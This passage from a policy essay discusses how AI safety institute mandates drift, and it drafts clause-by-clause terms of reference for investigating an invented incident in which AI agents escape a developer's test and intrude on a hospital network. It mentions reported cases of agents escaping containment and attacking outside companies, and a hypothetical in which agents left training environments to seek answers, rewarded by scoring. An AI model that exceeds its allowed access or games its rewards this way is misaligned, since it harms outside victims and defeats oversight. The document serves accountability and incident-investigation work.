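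It also matters whether an institute can still publish findings its government would rather not hear. In a letter to Burnham in November, the British institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is encouraging but only weak evidence of this independence, because Burnham wanted the warning published. A critical report on a system the government had bought would be stronger evidence.

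Internal papers would be the best evidence. If they showed that the institute's staff had proposed dropping bias in 2024 because they were making little progress, the favourable reading would be much more convincing. It would be much less convincing if staff first heard of the change when Kyle's office drafted the speech. Without those papers, the British change looks mostly like a description of work the institute was already doing, with a political message attached. The American change looks more political, because Lutnick gave a technical body a diplomatic job that favours one side in an argument about regulation.

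### Growth, narrowing and neglect

Ministers can divert an institute from its purpose by adding tasks until the staff can't do them properly, by telling it to leave something out, or by keeping the mandate intact but no longer funding the work. Outsiders can usually learn of the first two from announcements, but the loss of funding may appear only in the accounts, so they need to compare several years of figures.

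| | Budget | Staff | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by added tasks | Rises more slowly than the number of tasks | The same experts work on more projects | More subjects, with less depth on each |
| Narrowing by instruction | The total may hold steady while money moves between subjects | One team shrinks or closes while others grow | Work on one subject stops |
| Neglect | Falls, or stays flat while testing gets more expensive | Vacancies stay open and senior people leave | Everything slows down, with no announced change |

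The British institute's main risk is currently the growth of its mandate. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100. DSIT, the former science department, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If 100 people were spread evenly over six areas of risk, each area would have about 17. Adding international standards and help for other countries would reduce that to 12 or 13. Real teams are not equal, but new tasks can leave fewer people for existing ones, so a minister who adds a task should also state how many people will do it.

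None of these signs is conclusive alone. A fall in publications could mean neglect or that more of the results are secret. A team that disappears from the website may have moved to another department with its budget. The charter should therefore require the institute to publish its spending and staff numbers for each area of risk every year, along with the number of secret reports, even when it can't publish their titles. This would cost very little, although the institute might need to combine the figures for very small teams so that a hostile state couldn't work out who does what.

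The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, is an extreme case of neglect. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it still has a legal mandate. It has had no staff for three decades. Similarly, the order that created the Cyber Safety Review Board stayed in place after the board lost all its members.

### Protections and their costs

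Putting an institute's purpose in a statute stops a minister from changing it by announcement, but a badly worded purpose may then last for years because the legislature has no time to amend it. The statute doesn't protect the institute's budget either, as the technology office shows.

A protected core goes further by listing a few functions that the institute must always perform. For a safety institute, these might be testing the most capable models, studying loss of control and weapons risks, and warning the government. Reserving a share of the budget for the core is weak protection, because the amount falls when the budget is cut. A 60 per cent share of the British institute's £66 million would be about £40 million, but if ministers halved the budget, the institute would have to spend only £20 million on its core. A minimum number of specialist staff would be harder to get around, though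 it could oblige the institute to keep people on work that better tools had made unnecessary.

Requiring ministers to publish their reasons is less burdensome. Kyle's letter is a fairly good example, because it named the programmes that would deal with bias, so anyone could later check on them. But it came ten days after the announcement, too late to influence the decision. A better rule would require ministers to publish their reasons 30 days before removing a function, state who will take it over and how it will be funded, and invite the institute's head to comment publicly. Ministers should be able to add an urgent task immediately and explain it afterwards.

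A review clause requires the mandate to be re-examined by a set date. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, has several in Article 112. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, it must evaluate how the AI Office is working, including whether the Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. The Commission reports to the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.

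Reviewing the lists and the institution at different intervals is sensible, since the lists go out of date sooner. But the Commission runs the AI Office, so it will be judging itself. Four years is also a long time to wait, given how much changed between 2024 and 2026. A legislative committee or an auditor, with its own technical advisers, could review a national institute every two or three years. Reviews take staff time, and an unfriendly government can use one to cut the institute back. The reviewers should therefore have to consider what the institute failed to cover as well as what it could stop doing.

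A sunset clause ends the mandate unless legislators renew it. The deadline can force a decision, but the mandate can also lapse because legislators are busy with other things. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared data about attacks, had support in both parties. It still expired on 30 September 2025, as the government headed for a shutdown, and Congress did not revive it until November. A safety institute with an expiry date would also find it hard to hire in its final year, because researchers could take permanent jobs at AI developers for more money.

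It makes more sense to put sunset clauses on particular tasks. To limit growth, the British institute's work on G20 standards could end after Britain's presidency unless ministers renewed it with more staff. Exclusions could expire too. If Kyle's exclusion of bias had been set to expire after two years, a minister would have had to decide in early 2027 whether it still made sense, and the department that had promised to do the work would have had to show some results.

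### Whether AI moves too fast for a fixed mandate

One objection to all these protections is that nobody can predict what an institute will need to study. In May 2024 the British institute thought the next generation of models might include "truly capable agentic systems". A charter that had fixed the institute's tests then would have been badly out of date two years later, when agents were breaking into other companies' servers.

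This is a good argument against writing fixed tests into the mandate, but a weaker one against a fixed purpose. The 2023 policy paper already separated the two by stating that the institute would adjust its activities "within the scope of its headline mission". Finding out what advanced models can do and warning people about the dangers was a sensible purpose before agents were common, and it still is, but the list of risks needs frequent revision.

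The AI Security Institute says that its list of risks "may change over time" as it gathers views on how severe and common emerging risks are. But the statement doesn't commit anyone to publishing reasons for changes, which matter most when the institute removes a risk. Acceptable reasons might be that new evidence shows the risk is smaller than people thought, or that another named body has taken responsibility for it. "Ministers have other priorities" would also be an honest reason, and publishing it is better than dropping the risk without explanation.

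The EU AI Act uses a similar division for general-purpose models. The law sets out the regulation's purpose, while the Commission can change the computing threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This is quicker than passing a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council can still block a change before it takes effect.

Even an institute's purpose may need to change. "Minimise surprise" suited a government that knew little about frontier models in 2023. By November 2026, Burnham had been briefed in some detail on the danger of AI improving itself without human direction, and his harder problem was deciding what to do about it. An institute could fulfil its original mission by giving excellent warnings even if the government acted on none of them. The charter's reviewers should examine what happened after each serious warning and recommend a new purpose if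 the government's main need is no longer better information.

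## A draft mandate, clause by clause

The terms of reference below are for an invented incident, and nobody has tried them in a real investigation. They show how to turn the reasoning about purpose, scope, access and amendment into wording.

### The invented incident on day three

On Monday 5 April 2027, AI agents enter the network of an English hospital group and lock staff out of its booking system. The hospitals delay 40 appointments, but nobody dies. The group's security team traces the intrusion to an AI developer in London and phones it that afternoon. The developer, which had not noticed the intrusion, stops its test within the hour. A victim could realistically notice first. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

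The health secretary wants to publish terms of reference on Wednesday 7 April. By then the drafter knows that:

- the agents were taking an internal test, which the developer approved on 1 February;
- a contractor built the test, and a cloud company hosted it;
- the developer says the agents had no permission to use the internet;
- the developer deletes test logs after 30 days, so the logs from before 8 March have gone;
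- the hospital group plans to wipe and rebuild its booking server on Saturday;
- the developer has promised to cooperate, so the health secretary has decided to start without legal powers.

Nobody yet knows which models took part, whether they read patients' records, or whether anyone at the developer saw a warning.

### Purpose, questions and scope

> Clause 1 (purpose). The investigation's only purpose is to prevent similar incidents. The investigators will not decide anyone's civil or criminal liability, but they may state facts from which others could infer liability. They will not disclose what witnesses tell them in interviews unless a court orders them to.

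The second sentence follows section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*. A weaker clause would state the aim as "to establish the truth and hold those responsible to account". Patients might prefer that wording, but the engineer who set up the test would be less candid, and the investigators would have two aims with no guidance on which took priority.

> Clause 2 (questions). The investigators will answer these questions, in order of priority: (a) how did the agents leave the test and enter the hospital group's network, and which controls failed; (b) why did they act as they did, including any contribution from their training, their instructions or the test; (c) who approved the test, who saw any warning, and what did they do about it; and (d) what harm did the intrusion do, and why did the hospital group's defences not stop it? If the investigators cannot settle a question, they will list the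 explanations they tested and the evidence for and against each.

Questions (a) and (b) draw on METR's July 2026 list, and (c) adds the people whom that list barely covers. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme from aviation that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision, and the organisation. If the terms were only "to examine the agents' behaviour during the incident", the investigators would miss most of the causes at the last two levels.

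The wording "to identify the root cause" would push investigators to choose just one cause. The terms of reference of the inquiry into the abuse of patients at Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland avoid this by using the phrase "primary and secondary causes".

> Clause 3 (period). The investigation covers 1 February to 7 April 2027. The investigators may take evidence from any other date, and make findings about it, where it helps to explain events in that period.

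The weaker version starts on 8 March because the surviving logs start then. It would leave out how the test was approved, which emails and witnesses can still show. According to a hearing transcript from the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry (2025), the criminal investigation there similarly focused mainly on the six months before September 2017, when the hospital's cameras had been running. The inquiry's terms instead covered December 1999 to June 2021, a period the same transcript describes as demanding to examine.

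The Muckamore inquiry's period begins on 2 December 1999, a date that may owe more to the law than to the hospital's history. Under section 30 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a Northern Ireland minister needs the British government's consent to make an inquiry look at events before that date. The inquiry's terms soften this limit by letting it take account of evidence from outside the period. Clause 3 copies that right and adds the right to make findings.

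> Clause 4 (organisations and systems). The investigation covers every organisation that built, tested, hosted, approved or oversaw the agents, the test or the hospital group's network, including the developer, its contractors, the cloud company, the hospital group, the health department, the regulators and any predecessors. "The agents" means every AI system that took part in the intrusion, its earlier and later versions, and any software that monitored or controlled it.

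A hurried drafter would name only the developer, the hospital group and whichever model the developer mentioned by phone. The contractor that built the test could then decline to explain how the agents got out of it, and if a second model turned out to have led the intrusion, the developer could say that model's records were out of scope. The list includes the health department because it sets security standards for hospitals, even though its own minister is commissioning the work.

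> Clause 5 (exclusions). The investigation does not cover the hospitals' own use of AI, which played no known part in the incident. By 7 May the health secretary will name a body to examine that subject, and a date for its report. The exclusion lapses if the investigators find that the hospitals' use of AI did play a part.

The exclusion "the investigation does not cover the developer's safeguards, which the developer is reviewing" would remove half of question (a) from the investigation, even though it sounds modest. The full question would stay in the text, so readers would expect an answer that the investigators had no right to look for. The agreement on the Hugging Face breach had a similar exclusion.

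### Evidence and independence

> Clause 6 (access and preservation). From today, every organisation in clause 4 will keep all records, models, settings and messages that could help answer these questions, whatever their date, and will copy any system before repairing it. The developer will give the investigators complete, timestamped logs and let them interview staff and use the same version of the model. If it refuses a request, the investigators may publish the request and the refusal.

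Without legal powers, this clause binds only those who sign it, so the health secretary should get signatures from the developer, the contractor, the cloud company and the hospital group before announcing anything.

The weaker version is "the developer will provide relevant records on request". The developer would decide what was relevant, and its automatic deletion would continue, so the logs from 5 April would disappear on 5 May, two days before the first report is due. The hospital group would also wipe its server on Saturday, without any bad intent. Wijk and colleagues record that when OpenAI replaced an internal service in July 2026 to fix a security flaw, the change erased the messages that agents had left on an earlier message board. The transcripts OpenAI later gave them also lacked times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the times approximately. Clause 6 includes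 the times in the initial request, when they may still be easy to save.

> Clause 7 (independence). The president of the Royal Academy of Engineering will choose three investigators, who will publish their ties to every organisation in clause 4. The health department will put the whole budget into a separate account at the start. Nobody may dismiss an investigator except for incapacity, misconduct or a serious undeclared tie.

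The clause "The health secretary will appoint an independent expert" would be simpler, but the investigation covers the health secretary's own department. Anyone who disliked the findings could object that the health secretary chose the expert, even if they had been scrupulous.

The dismissal rule adapts section 12 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, under which a minister can't remove a panel member over a conflict of interest that the minister knew about when appointing them. Without this rule, a minister could appoint someone with a known conflict and later use it as an excuse to dismiss them. Section 11 helps with the shortage of independent specialists by letting an inquiry appoint assessors, experts who assist the panel without being members of it. As an assessor, an engineer with friends at the developer could explain how the agents worked and leave the findings to the panel.

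### Reports, replies and changes

> Clause 8 (timetable). The investigators will report the facts by 7 May 2027 and the causes by 4 October 2027, and either report may make recommendations. For each day an organisation is late with evidence, the second deadline moves one day later, and the investigators will publish the names of the organisations that were late.

These dates are 30 and 180 days after the terms take effect. A single report "within 180 days" would leave other developers waiting until October to learn how the agents got out. The first report should cover most of question (a) and the part of (d) about harm. Questions (b) and (c) will take longer, because (b) needs experiments and (c) needs interviews with people who may want time to check their messages. The drafter should run the sizing calculation before fixing either date, although on day three the number of documents will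 be little more than a guess.

> Clause 9 (publication). The investigators will publish both reports. An organisation may ask them to remove personal data, unfixed security flaws or details of training methods, but not material that is merely embarrassing. A retired judge will settle any dispute within 10 days. The investigators will state at the start of each report whether any removal affected its conclusions.

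The last sentence builds on the report by Wijk and colleagues, which opens with a short statement about redactions. The weaker version is "the health secretary will publish the reports, except for commercially sensitive information". A developer could call almost any fact about an unreleased model commercially sensitive. The weaker version also omits part of the test in section 25 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, which treats the disclosure of commercially sensitive information as a possible harm but requires whoever publishes an inquiry report to consider whether withholding the information would leave the public worried.

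> Clause 10 (replies). The investigators will base each recommendation on a stated finding, name who should act, and explain how an outsider could check the result. Those named will reply publicly within 14 days if the recommendation concerns agents still running, and within 90 days otherwise. The investigators will check progress six months after the second report.

At Muckamore, too, the terms make the recommendations depend on the findings. That discourages investigators from adding general advice they haven't gathered evidence for. If clause 10 said only that "the government will consider the recommendations carefully", the developer would have no duty to answer, and nobody could tell when the government had finished considering them.

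> Clause 11 (amendment). The investigators may ask the health secretary to change these terms if they find a cause the terms don't cover, have a request refused, or learn of a similar incident. The health secretary will publish a decision with reasons within 14 days, and the change takes effect if there is no decision by then. Removing a question, cutting the budget or ending the work early needs the investigators' written agreement or the approval of the judge in clause 9.

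The clause "The health secretary may amend these terms at any time" would grant a power close to the one British ministers already have, and would let the health secretary narrow the terms as easily as widen them. After any change, the investigators should publish a note of what changed and why, as the Lampard Inquiry did in the statement accompanying its final terms.

### Three later developments

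Suppose the investigators find in June that the behaviour began in training. Early in October 2026, four months before the period in clause 3, agents had started leaving their training environments to look for answers elsewhere, and the developer's scoring system had rewarded them for it.

Clause 3, together with clauses 2 and 6, resolves this. Question (b) is about training, the developer has had to keep its training records whatever their date, and the investigators can make findings about October. Under the Muckamore wording alone, they could have read those records, but a lawyer might have argued that a finding about a decision in October was outside the period. The agreement on the Hugging Face breach was stricter still and excluded similar behaviour in training altogether.

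The developer deleted the October logs long before day three, so no clause can recover them. But developers often save copies of a model at intervals during training. If these survive, the investigators could run the same test on each copy to see when the behaviour first appeared.

On 21 June, in the third month, a second developer reports that its agents have entered an insurance company's network. Clause 4 doesn't cover this developer, so the investigators would use clause 11. The health secretary would have to decide by 5 July, which leaves 91 days before the second report. The investigators should ask for one extra question, whether the two incidents share a cause, and leave the rest of the second incident to somebody else.

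They should also have some evidence of a shared cause before requesting an amendment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers both the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches. Grouping them is reasonable for a monitor, because in both cases agents under test attacked outside companies. But the agents reached the internet in different ways, so the breaches may not share a cause. In the invented case, the investigators could start with the contractor. If it built both tests, clause 4 already lets them ask about the first one, and they could use the answer to decide whether an amendment was worth requesting.

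Finally, suppose that on 17 May the developer refuses to let the investigators use the model, because it thinks the agents are too dangerous to run again. The draft fails in this case. Clause 6 lets the investigators publish the refusal, which might embarrass the developer but wouldn't answer question (b). Clause 11 lets them ask for legal powers, but the health secretary can say no. Clause 8 makes matters worse, because it delays the second report by a day for every day the refusal lasts, so the developer could postpone it for ever.

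The repair to clause 8 is to add "by no more than 60 days in total", which makes 3 December the latest possible date. Clause 6 needs more work. A new clause would replace its last sentence:

> Clause 6A (refusal). If an organisation does not meet a request within 10 days, the investigators will publish the refusal. Within 14 more days, the health secretary will either convert the investigation into an inquiry under the *Inquiries Act 2005* or publish reasons for not doing so. Until the investigators can use the model themselves, the developer will run the tests they specify while an investigator watches. The report will list every explanation that the investigators could not rule out because they lacked access, regardless of the results of the developer's own tests.

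The decision on legal powers would then be due by 10 June, nearly four months before the second report. Section 15 of the Act lets a minister convert an investigation after consulting its chair, and change its terms at the same time. The chair could then demand evidence, arguably including the model itself. If the developer said a demand was unreasonable, the chair would decide, weighing the information's likely importance. Ignoring a demand without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the chair can ask the High Court to enforce it. Conversion does not strengthen investigators' earlier orders, so they would have to send their requests again.

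These powers may still not be enough. The Act obliges the developer to hand over the model but doesn't clearly oblige anyone to run it, and a company could move the model and its engineers abroad. The clause therefore includes supervised tests and a list of what remains unknown. The Hillsborough Law might help with the public bodies in clause 4, though not with a private developer. MPs backed it in July 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026).

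The health secretary could have avoided much of this by using the Act from the start. But hearings would then have been public by default, which might have made the engineers more guarded, and the secretary would have had to find a chair within days.

### Turning the terms into a standing charter

Common Dreams, a news site, reports that two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, have called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents in the United States. They want it to be able to compel documents and testimony, employ staff who can examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. The hospital terms could be the starting point for such a body's charter, with four main changes.

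| | The hospital terms | A standing charter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The events of 5 April | An AI system acts outside its operator's limits and causes serious harm, or plausibly could have. The investigator decides which events qualify. |
| Funding | One fixed sum in a separate account | Parliament sets a budget for five years, with a reserve for one very large investigation. |
| Appointments | Three people for one case | Five members serve six-year terms that end in different years, and ministers can remove them only for listed reasons. |
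| Review date | None, because the work ends | A parliamentary committee reviews the charter after two years and then every three, beginning with the trigger. |

The clause that triggers an investigation is the hardest to write. Ezell and colleagues quote the OECD's definitions, which separate an incident, where an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, which "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Including both would cover near misses, but "plausibly" could include hundreds of events a year. The charter could require an investigation when harm passes a set level, and let the investigator choose which other events to investigate.

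The mandate should also let a report from anyone trigger an investigation. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. If only a developer's formal report could start an investigation, the investigation would start late whenever the developer failed to notice an intrusion, as in the hospital case.

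The reserve matters because one incident on the scale of the Hugging Face breach could use up a small body's annual budget. If the investigator had to ask ministers for more money each time, ministers could stop an awkward investigation by delaying their reply.

The duty to preserve evidence should become permanent and apply before anything goes wrong, so that a developer couldn't delete its test logs after 30 days. Legal powers would have to come from an act, because nobody can negotiate clause 6 with every developer in advance. The period, organisations and exclusions would still differ from case to case, so the charter should require the investigator to publish short terms of reference within a few days of starting each investigation. Clauses 1, 9 and 10 could stay almost as they are.

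### A checklist for a mandate someone else wrote

A narrow first investigation can fall short on several of these questions and still be useful if its mandate states the gaps and someone else has agreed to fill them.

1. What is the investigation for? If the text gives two purposes, which comes first?
2. Does at least one question concern a decision that a person made?
3. Start from the immediate failure and keep asking why. Do the terms permit an answer at each level, from the model to the regulator?
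4. Does the period begin with the decisions that led to the failure, or only where the surviving records begin? Can investigators make findings about earlier events?
5. Could a contractor, supplier or regulator say that the terms don't cover it? Could a developer say the same about another version of the model?
6. Who will examine each excluded subject, and by when?
7. Who holds the evidence for each question, and which clause gets it from them?
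8. When does the duty to preserve evidence begin? Does it stop automatic deletion, and repairs that would wipe a system?
9. What happens the day after somebody refuses a request?
10. Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the investigators? Is any of them also under investigation?
11. Could this team read the likely evidence before the deadline? Would anyone gain by handing it over late?
12. Who can remove text from the report, and on what grounds? Will readers know that something is missing?
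13. Who must reply to the recommendations, by what date, and who will check what they did?
14. Can the commissioner drop a question, cut the budget or end the work without anyone else's agreement?
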